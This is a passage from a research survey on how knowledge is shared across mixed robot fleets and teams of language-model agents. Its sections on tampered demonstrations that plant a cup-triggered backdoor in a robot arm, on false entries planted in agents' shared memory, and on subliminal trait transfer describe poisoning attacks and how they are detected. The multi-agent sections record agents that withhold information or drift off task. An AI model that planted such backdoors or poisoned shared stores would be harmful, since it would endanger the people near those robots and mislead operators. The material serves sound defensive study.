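Whether a robot can rely on the cloud depends on how long it can wait for an answer. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of connected humanoid robots, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) conclude that planning, learning and model updates can tolerate network delay, but balance cannot, because a walking robot may fall if a correction arrives late. One commercial humanoid plans its movements 200 times a second and adjusts its joints about a thousand times a second. A cart, by contrast, can usually brake and wait if the connection fails.

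In the 96-robot trial, the policy ran in the cloud. The robots sent camera images to six servers and received about a second's worth of movements at a time. Most operations on the reply channel took 200 to 250 milliseconds, including any wait for the computation. Fewer than 1 per cent took longer than a second, and for robots working at a table, a late reply only slows the work.

During a one-second delay, a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel farther than the dispatcher's original gap. Even if only one reply in 200 took that long, a cart that sent a request every second would face 18 such delays an hour. It could still get its route from the cloud, but it could not rely on the cloud for braking commands.

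A recording of one phone-packaging attempt took up about 1.6 gigabytes, and the fleet completed 24 attempts a minute, so it produced roughly 5 gigabits of data per second. The trial had a dedicated link of 30 gigabits per second. A warehouse with an ordinary connection could store recordings on an edge server and send them overnight, but the robots would learn more slowly.

Connections also fail, and replies that arrive afterwards can be dangerous. If a robot's control program crashes while the cloud is working out its next movement, somebody may move the arm before the program restarts, and the reply would then apply to the arm's old posture. The trial's system prevented this by giving every restarted program a new identity and discarding replies addressed to the old one. For mines, where robots are often out of contact, Liu and colleagues propose storing packets on the robot and exchanging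 them once the connection returns, but they did not test this. A robot that reconnects after a long time may still hold knowledge that the others have withdrawn.

### Different versions in one fleet

Updates reach robots at different times, so a fleet that keeps learning will sometimes run several versions of its policy at once. In the phone-packaging trial with 16 robots, success was highest, at 86.7 per cent, when a new version was sent out every 500 training steps. It fell to 80.0 per cent with updates every 1,500 steps and to 75.0 per cent with updates every 100. The researchers suggest that very frequent updates may leave too little time to gather experience with each version.

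Those robots worked at separate tables and did not have to predict one another, but carts that share an aisle do. Suppose an old version gives way to traffic from the right, and a new one gives way to whoever arrives first. If 12 of 25 carts have the new version, two carts chosen at random will have different versions 52 per cent of the time. Two such carts could both enter a crossing at once, even though each version would be safe if the whole fleet used it.

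The operator can avoid this by updating all the carts while they are parked, but then a bad version reaches the whole fleet at once. Updating a few carts first limits the damage and gives people time to notice it, but it creates the mix of versions that can cause trouble at a crossing. A staged update is therefore safe only if the new version works with the old one, and engineers have to test the two together before updating the first cart. The cloud servers in the 96-robot trial attached a version number to each reply. Carts could likewise broadcast their version numbers, and follow the old rule whenever they meet a cart that has not been updated.

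Silicon Language would make such mixtures permanent, because each robot decides which packets to adopt and when to roll back. This choice protects a robot from knowledge that does not suit its body. But its neighbours can no longer predict its behaviour from its make or age, so they need a current record of what it has adopted.

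## Experiments on errors that spread through shared knowledge

Robots that learn from one another also pass on mistakes, and sharing can make a mistake look better supported than it was. Suppose the drone wrongly labels part of aisle 4 in the warehouse map as closed to pickers, although a picker is there on one pass in 50. The carts use the map to interpret their camera images. Their person detector recognises 95 per cent of people and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of empty passes. With the correct figure of 1 in 50, the odds that an alarm is real are (1/49) × (0.95/0.01), or about 2 to 1, and the cart slows down. If the map gives the chance of a person as 1 in 10,000, the odds are about 1 to 105. The cart then dismisses the alarm and records another pass without people.

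After 25 carts make 20 passes each in a day, the map has 500 reports that agree with the label, even though a picker was in the aisle on about ten of those passes. The reports all depend on the drone's one error, although they look like independent confirmations. The raw alarms would have been evidence against the label, because the carts would have had about 14, compared with five in an empty aisle. A scanner that stops the cart for any object would still protect the picker, but it would not correct the map.

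Researchers have tested how errors spread through model updates, training recordings and shared memories.

### Updates from a broken robot

In federated learning, a faulty member affects the others because the members' models are averaged. Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Easy Clients*, using eight simulated wheeled robots that learned to reach a goal with laser readings but no map. Four robots practised in an empty arena, two among randomly placed pillars and two in a fixed grid of pillars. In the fault test, one of the grid robots moved at random during training, as a robot with a damaged motor might. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the shared policy reached the goal without a collision.

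| How the server combined updates | Five layouts: no fault | One faulty robot | Grid only: no fault | One faulty robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68.7 | 55.0 | 61.4 | 33.6 |
| Weighted by reward | 57.9 | 67.0 | 35.9 | 56.6 |
| FedDIA | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |

With plain averaging, success in the empty arena stayed at 99 per cent despite the fault. Success fell in the harder layouts, most of all in the one where the faulty robot worked, so an operator who tested the new policy only in an open hall would have missed the drop.

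Weighting by reward gives less influence to a robot that scores badly. This protects the fleet from the faulty robot but also discounts working robots in difficult places. When no robot was faulty, success in the grid was 25 points lower than with plain averaging. The method did better with the faulty robot than without it. Tun and colleagues do not explain why, and they trained each method only three times.

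FedDIA, their own method, looks at improvement instead. Each robot tests the shared model in its own surroundings, trains it there and tests it again. The server scales each robot's improvement *I* and the difficulty of its surroundings *D* from 0 to 1, and calculates

score = *I*(1 + *D*)

Each robot's weight is proportional to exp(score), so an honest robot in a difficult environment gains influence as long as it is still learning. A robot that doesn't improve scores 0, but the method never excludes a robot completely. In a fleet of eight, each keeps at least about 2 per cent of the weight. The extra test takes about 15 per cent of each round's time. The server relies on robots to report their own scores, and one that greatly exaggerates its score could get up to about half the total weight. The method therefore protects better against faulty robots than dishonest ones.

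Filters that compare the updates themselves still struggle when honest members differ, as the earlier proofs predict and *ProDiGy* (2025) notes. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum may switch between honest subgroups, or mistake a harmful update that lies between them for the honest consensus. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that centred clipping, which did well in Karimireddy and colleagues' test without faulty members, can give biased results when data differ greatly and many members are outliers. It proposes a less biased rule. *LEAN* (2026), a method for members with poor connections and dissimilar data, assumes that all members are honest and so avoids the problem.

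### Two tampered recordings among 200

Tampered training data can do harm in much smaller amounts. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on four tasks, using 200 clean demonstrations and two tampered ones for each task. The arm worked normally unless a certain cup was on the table. Without the cup, it completed 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for an arm trained only on clean data. With the cup present, it failed at its assigned task in 72 of 80 trials, and in 46 it carried out a different task chosen by the attacker.

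A difference of two trials in 80 is well within chance, so an ordinary acceptance test would probably have passed the tampered policy.

The experiment assumed that the attacker controlled the training process as well as the two recordings. With this control, the robots completed the attacker's task in 78 per cent of trials in simulations with four models. With an older method, which mixes the same 1 per cent of tampered recordings into ordinary training, they did so in only 13 per cent. But the older method still made the robots fail at their assigned task in 80 per cent of trials with the object present, compared with 13 per cent for untampered models. Someone who could only contribute recordings might therefore struggle to direct a robot but could still stop it from doing its job.

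Huang and colleagues tried to repair one simulated model by training it further on clean data, and separately by blurring or compressing its camera images. These measures reduced the attacker's success rate from 86 per cent to between 73 and 77 per cent. They also reduced normal performance by 0.6 to 5 percentage points, a drop that would affect every robot with that policy. Huang and colleagues did not test a filter that discards rare recordings. Such a filter might remove the two tampered demonstrations, but in a mixed fleet, two unusual recordings among 202 could just as easily be valid ones from the only tall cart.

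Evidence from other physical robots is weaker. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) scripted the robot's movements in its physical demonstration instead of using a tampered policy, and left measured trials for later. *State Backdoor* (2026) used 100 real recordings for each of five robot-arm tasks, but its main setting tampered with 10 per cent of the training data, which a fleet operator would be more likely to notice than the 1 per cent in Huang and colleagues' trial.

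### False entries in a shared memory

Agents built on language models often save notes about past tasks and look them up when a similar task arises. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that one false entry in a shared store can influence every agent whose queries match it. The entry may go unused for several rounds, so a check on current messages between agents can miss it.

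*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for groups in which one or a few members plant false entries that look like ordinary experience. The defence is a program that records where each entry came from and how it has travelled. It combines eight warning signs into a risk score between 0 and 1, with origin and route making up 44 per cent of the weight. The program checks an entry when an agent writes it or looks it up, when it moves from a private store to a shared one, and when another agent reuses it. It can quarantine a suspicious entry, which keeps the entry stored but prevents agents from using it.

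In a test where agents chose actions in everyday apps, the defence succeeded in 88.4 per cent of cases when it used all four checks and in 65.0 per cent when it checked only at look-up. Damage from entries that agents had looked up fell from 21.6 to 0.1 per cent. These figures are averages over four patterns of communication, all tested with the same language model. They suggest that a warehouse should check the drone's label before adding it to the shared map, as well as when a cart reads it.

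The rules could also block honest but unusual members. Under the published weights, a report from an unverified outside source scores about 0.36 if it carries four signs of having passed from agent to agent. This exceeds the 0.34 limit for sharing, even if the report is correct and its wording raises no suspicion. Trust in an entry rises by 0.03 when a task that used it succeeds and falls by 0.05 when the task fails, so an entry loses trust on average if fewer than 62.5 per cent of those tasks succeed. If carts manage a difficult ramp on only half their attempts, a correct note about the ramp will gradually lose trust, much as weighting by reward discounts robots in hard places.

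The main results also depend on information that a warehouse would not have. An evaluator with the correct answers told the program whether each task had succeeded, and in one set of tests some risk data came from the roles the researchers had assigned to the attackers. The attackers generally did not know about the defence. No robots took part, so the results apply more to programs like the dispatcher than to the carts.

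### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these checks look for something suspicious in the shared material, but some influences may leave no visible sign. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment as follows:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats.
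2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything else.
3. Another model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without ever receiving the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often says cats.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that a teacher model could pass the trait to a student through numbers only if both started from the same base model, with the same trained weights. Their mathematical explanation is that imitating the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher if both started with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) similarly attributes the weaker transfer between different models to internal directions specific to each model.

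Later work found that the effect is weaker between different models but does not always disappear. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared students with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the typical rise in those students' probability of naming it. All rows involve Pythia, a family of small language models.

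| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

The trait passed between different models even more easily when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word or part of a word. It did so in 26 of 30 pairings, and students with the same base model as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

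The effect also depends on how the student is trained and tested. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when training could change all of a model's weights. One student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but in only 13 per cent without that instruction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that the effect is only a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts training to a few directions of change. When students were trained on the same 25,800 number lists, 87 per cent of answers named cats under the tightest restriction, compared with 3 per cent when all weights could change. With much more data, unrestricted training also passed on the trait. An engineer who restricts an update to keep it harmless could therefore strengthen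 a hidden influence.

Traits may pass between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that traits passed through filtered text regardless of which model wrote it or learned from it. The effect survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model reworded every sample. Feng and colleagues point to follow-up work in which people and language models could often find subtle traces of the trait in such text, so part of the effect may come from ordinary content that the filters missed.

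For a mixed fleet, different base models seem to offer some protection against hidden influence through numbers. But different makers, such as A and B, could adapt the same base model. Different base models also do not protect against explicit errors, because any cart that can read the drone's false label can act on it, whatever model the cart runs. The experiments mostly concern animal preferences in language models, so they do not show whether a dangerous driving habit could pass between robots through numbers.

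### Checking knowledge before it spreads

A record of origin would help with the false label in aisle 4. If every report listed the information it relied on, the map program could detect that all 500 reports depended on one label and would not count them as separate evidence. Such a record shows who made a claim but not whether the claim is true. Xiong and colleagues tested recorded origin, but only together with their other checks and only for agents' memories. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) observes that existing robust rules in federated learning examine the update a member sends but not the data behind it.

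The receiver can also test what it gets. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server has its own trusted data. The method needs only one honest participant besides the server, and no estimate of how many others are faulty. On three image-recognition benchmarks, it did better than the median, the trimmed mean and Krum under several attacks. In a mixed fleet, the trusted data would have to cover every kind of member. Otherwise, a good update from the only tall cart might look useless. Silicon Language, the packet system for unlike robots, also has the receiver run a trial, but this is still largely untested. Such a trial could miss a fault like the one in Huang and colleagues' arm, which would not show up unless the cup was present.

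Staged release, in which a few members try an update first, is so far mainly a proposal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend combining it with ways to detect harmful updates. One detector tries to reconstruct an update from a condensed form of the sender's knowledge, which should be harder if someone has fabricated the update. Nguyen and colleagues also report that researchers have not tested how existing systems for sharing skills between humanoids handle corrupted updates.

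The rarer the fault, the longer the first stage should last. Suppose two carts each make 50 trips a day to test an update that causes a visible error on one trip in 200. The chance of seeing at least one error is 39 per cent on the first day and 97 per cent after a week. But if the error appears only near a particular object, the test may not reveal it until a cart comes near that object. The first group should also include a cart from each maker.

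### Undoing an error that has spread

Quarantine works best before other agents have used an entry, because removing the original does not remove the conclusions they have drawn from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a correction may reach one agent while another keeps a rule derived from the error, and the sender may have no authority to change the other agent's memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, finds that shared-memory systems generally leave unclear how to withdraw an entry or control its spread. Complete rollback across a group of agents therefore remains a proposal.

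In the warehouse, a manager could correct the label on aisle 4 in a minute. But the dispatcher may already have saved a note that the aisle is good for fast deliveries, and maker B may have trained a new policy on a week of fast passes through it. Correcting the label would change neither the note nor the policy. Further training on sound data may not repair the policy, since 5,000 steps of it left 85 per cent of the attack's effect in Huang and colleagues' simulated model. The operator could restore the last policy from before the false label if someone had kept it and knew when the error began, but the carts would lose everything useful they had learned since.

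## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

A large warehouse could divide the dispatcher's work among several language-model agents. One might read incoming orders, another might plan routes, and a third, supplied by the drone's maker, might schedule its flights. They would coordinate mostly by writing to one another, so the fleet's safety would depend partly on whether each agent interprets the others' messages correctly.

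### What a protocol settles

The simplest way to connect agents is with messages in ordinary language. The route planner writes "check that aisle 4 is clear", and the drone's agent replies "aisle 4 is clear". The agents' makers don't have to agree on a format beforehand, but each agent has to interpret the messages it receives.

Two protocols add some structure. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects agents to tools and data. A server lists its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The agent picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a card that lists its name, address and skills, and what proof of identity callers must provide. Other agents read the card, send it tasks and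 receive the results.

Neither protocol verifies that a description is true or that both sides interpret it the same way. Suppose the drone's card lists the ability to check whether an aisle is clear. The drone's maker means clear of obstacles at flying height, but the route planner takes it to mean clear of people. The planner then sends a cart towards a picker, even though both agents have followed the protocol.

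Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, found that agents misunderstand each other even when they run in the same software framework and communicate in ordinary language. In one run, the agent managing a phone app did not tell its supervisor what form the username had to take. The supervisor didn't ask and kept failing to log in. The researchers attribute such failures to the agents' poor grasp of what others need to know, which a standard message format would not improve.

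### Fourteen types of failure

Cemri and colleagues built their list of failures from traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did. Six experts started without a prepared list and read 150 traces from five frameworks, until they found no new kinds of failure. Three of them then independently labelled 15 traces in rounds of five, revising the definitions after each round. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

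OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. It matched the experts on 94 per cent of labels, but chance alone would have produced about 74 per cent agreement because most types of failure are absent from most traces. The model missed 23 per cent of the failures the experts marked, and about one in six of those it reported was a false alarm. The table shows each type's share of all the failures found.

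| Category | Types of failure (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps 15.7; not recognising that the task is finished 12.4; breaking the task's requirements 11.8; losing earlier conversation 2.8; abandoning the assigned role 1.5 | 44.2 |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2; drifting off the task 7.4; not asking for clarification 6.8; restarting the conversation 2.2; ignoring another agent 1.9; withholding information 0.9 | 32.4 |
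| Checking | Checking wrongly 9.1; checking too little or not at all 8.2; stopping too early 6.2 | 23.5 |

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives different totals for the same study (41.8, 36.9 and 21.3 per cent), which apparently come from an earlier version with about 200 traces.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the study as evidence that most failures come from poor coordination. The shares of each type of failure support this only if coordination is defined broadly. A single agent can also repeat a step or act against its own reasoning, and if cases of acting against reasoning are excluded, the share for misalignment between agents falls to 19 per cent. The study didn't test single agents for comparison, so it can't show how many of the failures were caused by using a team.

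The frameworks failed on 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks, though the tasks differed between frameworks. Most traces came from GPT-4o and other models that are now several generations old, so current failure rates may be quite different.

In two frameworks that simulate software companies, faulty checks occurred in both successful and failed runs, whereas agents withheld information or failed to recognise when to stop only in failed runs. Cemri and colleagues conclude that these last two problems are more likely to make a run fail. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 runs per framework. If that was the sample size, the conclusion rests on two runs in which agents withheld information and four in which they failed to recognise when to stop.

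### What the fixes achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of fix in AG2, a framework they used for school mathematics. A clearer prompt that asked for verification raised accuracy from 84.8 to 89.8 per cent with GPT-4 and from 84.3 to 89.0 per cent with GPT-4o. Dividing the work among a solver, a programmer and a verifier raised accuracy almost as much with GPT-4o but brought no clear gain with GPT-4.

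ChatDev, one of the simulated software companies, originally completed eight of 32 programming tasks (25 per cent). It completed 11 (34 per cent) when only senior agents could end a conversation, and 13 (41 per cent) when work continued until the agent playing the chief technology officer accepted every review. The increase from eight to 13 could be due to chance. On a standard programming test, where ChatDev already scored 90 per cent, neither fix added more than two points.

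Later work has done more to extend the categories than to repeat the count. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), working with IBM Research, applied the categories to agents that handle computer outages. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication errors in discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it does not show how often the same errors occur in discussions that end in a correct one.

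*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of language-model agents, gives another reason to be cautious about automatic labels. Failed runs often finished without an error message, and several language models gave different explanations for the same failure. A judge could also pass a failed run because the correct answer appeared somewhere in the record. In the warehouse, a judge might approve a plan because one agent had mentioned the picker, even though the cart's final route did not take that warning into account.

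### How far errors grow

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared team structures under more controlled conditions, giving each structure the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They ran nine models on tasks such as web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft and software repair. The table shows averages over 260 combinations of model, structure and test.

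| Structure | Tasks completed (%) | Turns per task | Error factor in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers simply joined | 37.0 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3 | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and direct contact | 45.2 | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column is an estimate, based on the length and content of the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It shows a 17-fold increase without a coordinator and a fourfold increase with one, but it is hard to interpret for independent agents, which exchange no messages and had no coordination failures by the researchers' own count. Kim and colleagues found that failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply that independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single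 agent, and that teams with a coordinator failed almost exactly as often as a single agent.

A simple model also shows that the 17-fold figure cannot describe failed tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers *n* agents that each get their own part of a task wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole fails if any error survives. If a coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors, the probability of failure is

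1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

For three agents that each err 10 per cent of the time, this gives a team failure rate of 27 per cent without checks and 7 per cent if the coordinator catches three errors in four. Under these assumptions, a team of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent, and the teams in the main comparison had at most four members.

The value of a team depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, agents could study company filings, news and operations separately, and a coordinator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. In the Minecraft test, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object. A team used up its budget by assigning one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see. Kim and colleagues suggest that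 extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The regression term behind this threshold was clear in their first analysis, but not after they allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

Small differences in performance between team structures may be due to chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two ways for agents to learn of each other's failures: looking up a shared record themselves, or having the framework intervene. On the same customer-service tasks, agents that looked up the record did 18 percentage points better in one round and 3 points worse in the next, which differed only in its random seed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* adds that a new structure usually also changes what each agent can see. If the route planner does better under a coordinator, it may be because the coordinator shows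 it the battery levels.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A warehouse might use a second model to check the first one's plans. Two models from the same maker may overlook the same picker, so a model from another maker seems the better choice. How much it helps depends on how often the two models make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two large collections of test results, one of which covered 349 models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one collection and 60 per cent in the other, roughly double the rate expected by chance or more. A program that accepts a plan whenever two such models agree would therefore miss about half of the cases where both are wrong. Models built on the same base model agreed more often,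 in one case on 97 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Agreement on wrong answers was also higher among more accurate models, which may make them worse at checking one another.

Models' errors overlap partly because of the tests themselves. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that models sometimes agreed on a "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that an OpenAI model and Anthropic models shared some confident errors, but the comparison included only 12 shared wrong answers and was not statistically significant.

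Mixing still helps when agents answer questions. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation ρ, a team of *N* is worth about

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.5, 30 agents are worth fewer than two. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had teams of up to 30 agents debate difficult questions and estimated how much they could be worth at any size. Teams from one model family reached a ceiling of 1.2 to 1.7 independent agents, depending on the test, and teams from three families reached 1.8 to 2.9. Good selection adds to this. In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), teams chosen partly for errors that rarely coincide did better than teams chosen only for each member's quality.

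### When unlike models have to act together

Agents that move goods often have to time their actions, unlike agents that answer questions. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests joint action in ALEM, a simulated survival world where three agents with different roles gather materials, build and fight. For some tasks they must act at the same moment, and for others one agent has a short time to finish what another began. In the hardest setting, an agent that attempts a job outside its role succeeds only 10 per cent of the time.

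The researchers scored coordination tasks separately from ordinary ones, as a percentage of the available reward. In the hardest setting, teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.5% on coordination. GPT-5.4 had the second-best score on ordinary tasks, 11.8%, but scored only 4.2% on coordination, so skill at working alone did not carry over to coordination. When the agents could no longer send messages, the Gemini teams' coordination score fell to 5.3%.

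Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams in the same setting and compared each with the average of three uniform teams, one for each model in the mixed team. Mixed teams scored 1.1 points higher on ordinary tasks but 3.3 points lower on coordination, where all six scored below the uniform-team average. The researchers suggest that the models may differ in how they communicate and how far ahead they plan.

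A weak member could also explain much of the loss, since a joint task fails if one participant does. Three of the six teams scored between their weakest model's uniform team and the average, as expected if the weakest member held the others back. Two more scored slightly below the weakest uniform team. Only the sixth team's score clearly needs another explanation. That team, with Gemini as the warrior and two Gemma models in the other roles, scored 5.0, although the weakest of the three uniform teams had scored 8.8. When the same models swapped roles, the score rose to 8.6. Assigning the roles badly may therefore lower the score as much as mixing the models does.

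Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed teams on web research. With a coordinator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than uniform teams of the stronger model. Without a coordinator, they scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member.

Whether mixing pays depends on how many errors the second model catches and how many misunderstandings it adds. Let *e* be the share of plans that contain an error. A checker of the same make misses a share *m*₁ of these, and one of another make misses a smaller share *m*₂. If the second checker adds misunderstandings in a share *u* of tasks, it reduces the total only when

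*e*(*m*₁ − *m*₂) > *u*

Suppose 2 plans in 100 are wrong, and the first checker misses 80 per cent of the errors while the second misses 50 per cent. The second checker then prevents 0.6 more errors per 100 plans than the first, so one misunderstanding per 100 plans would outweigh the gain. The operator can reduce the harm from misunderstandings by allowing the second checker only to veto plans. Most misunderstandings would then delay an order, whereas a misunderstanding between two agents that jointly control a crossing could cause a collision.

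### When a provider changes the model

Operators do not always decide when a model changes. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, while Kim and colleagues were still conducting their study, so they had to run their last two tests without it. A warehouse whose route planner relied on that model would have had to replace it, even if its team of agents was working well.

When one agent's model is replaced, the other agents' instructions may suit only the old model. The three-role team in AG2 brought a clear gain with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4, with everything else unchanged. Cemri and colleagues also ran ChatDev on 100 tasks with each of two open models. Agents drifted off the task in 9 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder and 76 with the much smaller CodeLlama, and an agent ignored another in 2 and 42 runs respectively. The comparison shows that a model can change how a team works together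 as well as how good its answers are, although few operators would accept such a downgrade.

A new model may also write in a form that other programs cannot read. *MASLab* (2025) studied failures in AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must use a fixed format to list the agents it recruits. With one Qwen model, badly formatted output accounted for 22 to 57 per cent of the failures, depending on the test. Such errors are easy to detect, but a change of units would be worse. If the old planner gave the gap between carts in centimetres and the new one gave it in metres, the carts would accept 1.2 as a valid number, read it as centimetres and almost touch.

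These experiments changed the model for every agent in a team, so they are only indirect evidence about a mixed team in which one member changes and the others still base their predictions on its old behavior.

Engineers look for such changes with regression tests. They keep a fixed set of tasks, run the old and new versions on each, and examine those where the results differ. For the warehouse, the tasks could be recorded orders that the whole team replays with simulated carts. Testing the new model alone would not reveal that the drone's agent misreads the model's messages.

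An engineer needs to run each task more than once, because language models can answer the same request differently each time. The 18-point lead that disappeared in the second round had passed the usual test of statistical significance. Even if the runs are independent, the engineer needs about 430 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in success from 95 to 90 per cent. The engineer again needs to count dangerous errors separately. The tests also have to be run before the provider withdraws the old model, because the engineer can't compare the new model with it afterwards.

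### Language models as planners for unlike robots

A language model that plans for robots can propose steps that no robot can carry out. SayCan, an early system for single robots, addressed this by multiplying an estimate of how useful a step would be for the instruction by an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed at it. The same idea could help a dispatcher choose between robots. Suppose it needs a label from a high shelf. Sending a cart scores 0.9 × 0 = 0, because the cart can't reach the shelf, while sending a drone scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

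Yan and colleagues describe two systems that plan for mixed teams of robots. EMOS uses language-model agents to reason about what each robot's body can do and assign roles. RoboOS-NeXT combines a high-level planner with each robot's own skills and a shared memory. That memory could also spread false entries. Yan and colleagues consider the field still early. Coordination often depends on a central program, and it is still hard to tell whether one robot's experience applies to a robot with a different body.

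Yan and colleagues tested a small part of the problem in their own experiment, which they do not present as an evaluation of the whole approach. Robots searched for objects, and a newly added robot benefited from the team's merged memory of the place. This result supports letting a new cart read the fleet's map, but it does not show how safely a language model can direct carts and drones together.

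ALEM's scores can't fill this gap, because they measure reward in a game, not how close robots come to people. An experiment on a mixed warehouse would have to record completed orders, impossible assignments and safety violations separately, and count how often the robots' safety filters corrected the plan. Otherwise, a planner that completes every order only because the filters keep stopping its carts would score very well on completed orders, even though one wrong braking figure could cause an accident.

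## Records of field trials, outages and accidents

In an experiment, researchers choose which agents to change and which faults to introduce. Investigation reports, regulators' files and operators' accounts also cover unplanned faults, some of which began with a telephone line or an unlit traffic light. Few of these records concern mixed fleets of robots. The most detailed of those few come from a 2021 competition held underground.

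### Mixed teams in tunnels and caves

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Subterranean Challenge (SubT) to test robot teams that search for objects in tunnels, caves and underground city spaces. The final had time limits of 30 minutes for a preliminary round and 60 for the prize run, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which recreated the contest's conditions for 16 missions. Robots could drop small radio relays to extend the range of communication. Each team had one human supervisor near the entrance. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the winning team's account, nobody else could communicate with the robots once they had entered the course.

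Team CoSTAR brought eight robots to the final: three with wheels, three with four legs and two drones. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), the team's own account, reports that the team deployed them as planned in only one run. Ten minutes into that run, a legged robot lost radio contact. It fell 80 seconds later with 22 artifact messages still in its outgoing queue. Some of the messages may have been about the same object, but none had reached the supervisor. A rule that sends a robot back into range once it holds a certain number of unsent messages would limit such losses but leave the robot less time to search.

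In the final round, CoSTAR's robots had unexpected failures in their internal locomotion systems, not in the autonomy equipment the team had mounted on them. Pandemic restrictions had kept the team away from its laboratory and robots, and the team blames some of its problems on insufficiently integrated hardware. Most of the interruptions in the 96-robot trial also came from ordinary computer and network faults.

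Team MARBLE's supervisor still did a good deal of the work. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that the supervisor intervened manually five times in the team's prize run, and that seven of the 18 artifacts the team scored came from the robots' video. The team found communication easier than it had expected. Video needs a good connection, so the team might have missed several of those seven artifacts on a harsher course.

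*Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) cites an analysis of the final which found that mixing robots was crucial to the teams' performance, but that "the human teammate is often the critical performance limiter." Two teams made the supervisor's or the engineers' job easier by hiding some of the differences between robots. In earlier rounds, the CERBERUS supervisor had used different computers for different robots. For the final, the team built one interface with separate modules for controlling missions and reporting artifacts. Team CSIRO Data61 had tracked, four-legged and six-legged robots as well as drones, but *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) explains that the team gave them all the same sensing capabilities. That probably made their maps easier to combine, since the team did not have to reconcile data from different kinds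 of sensors.

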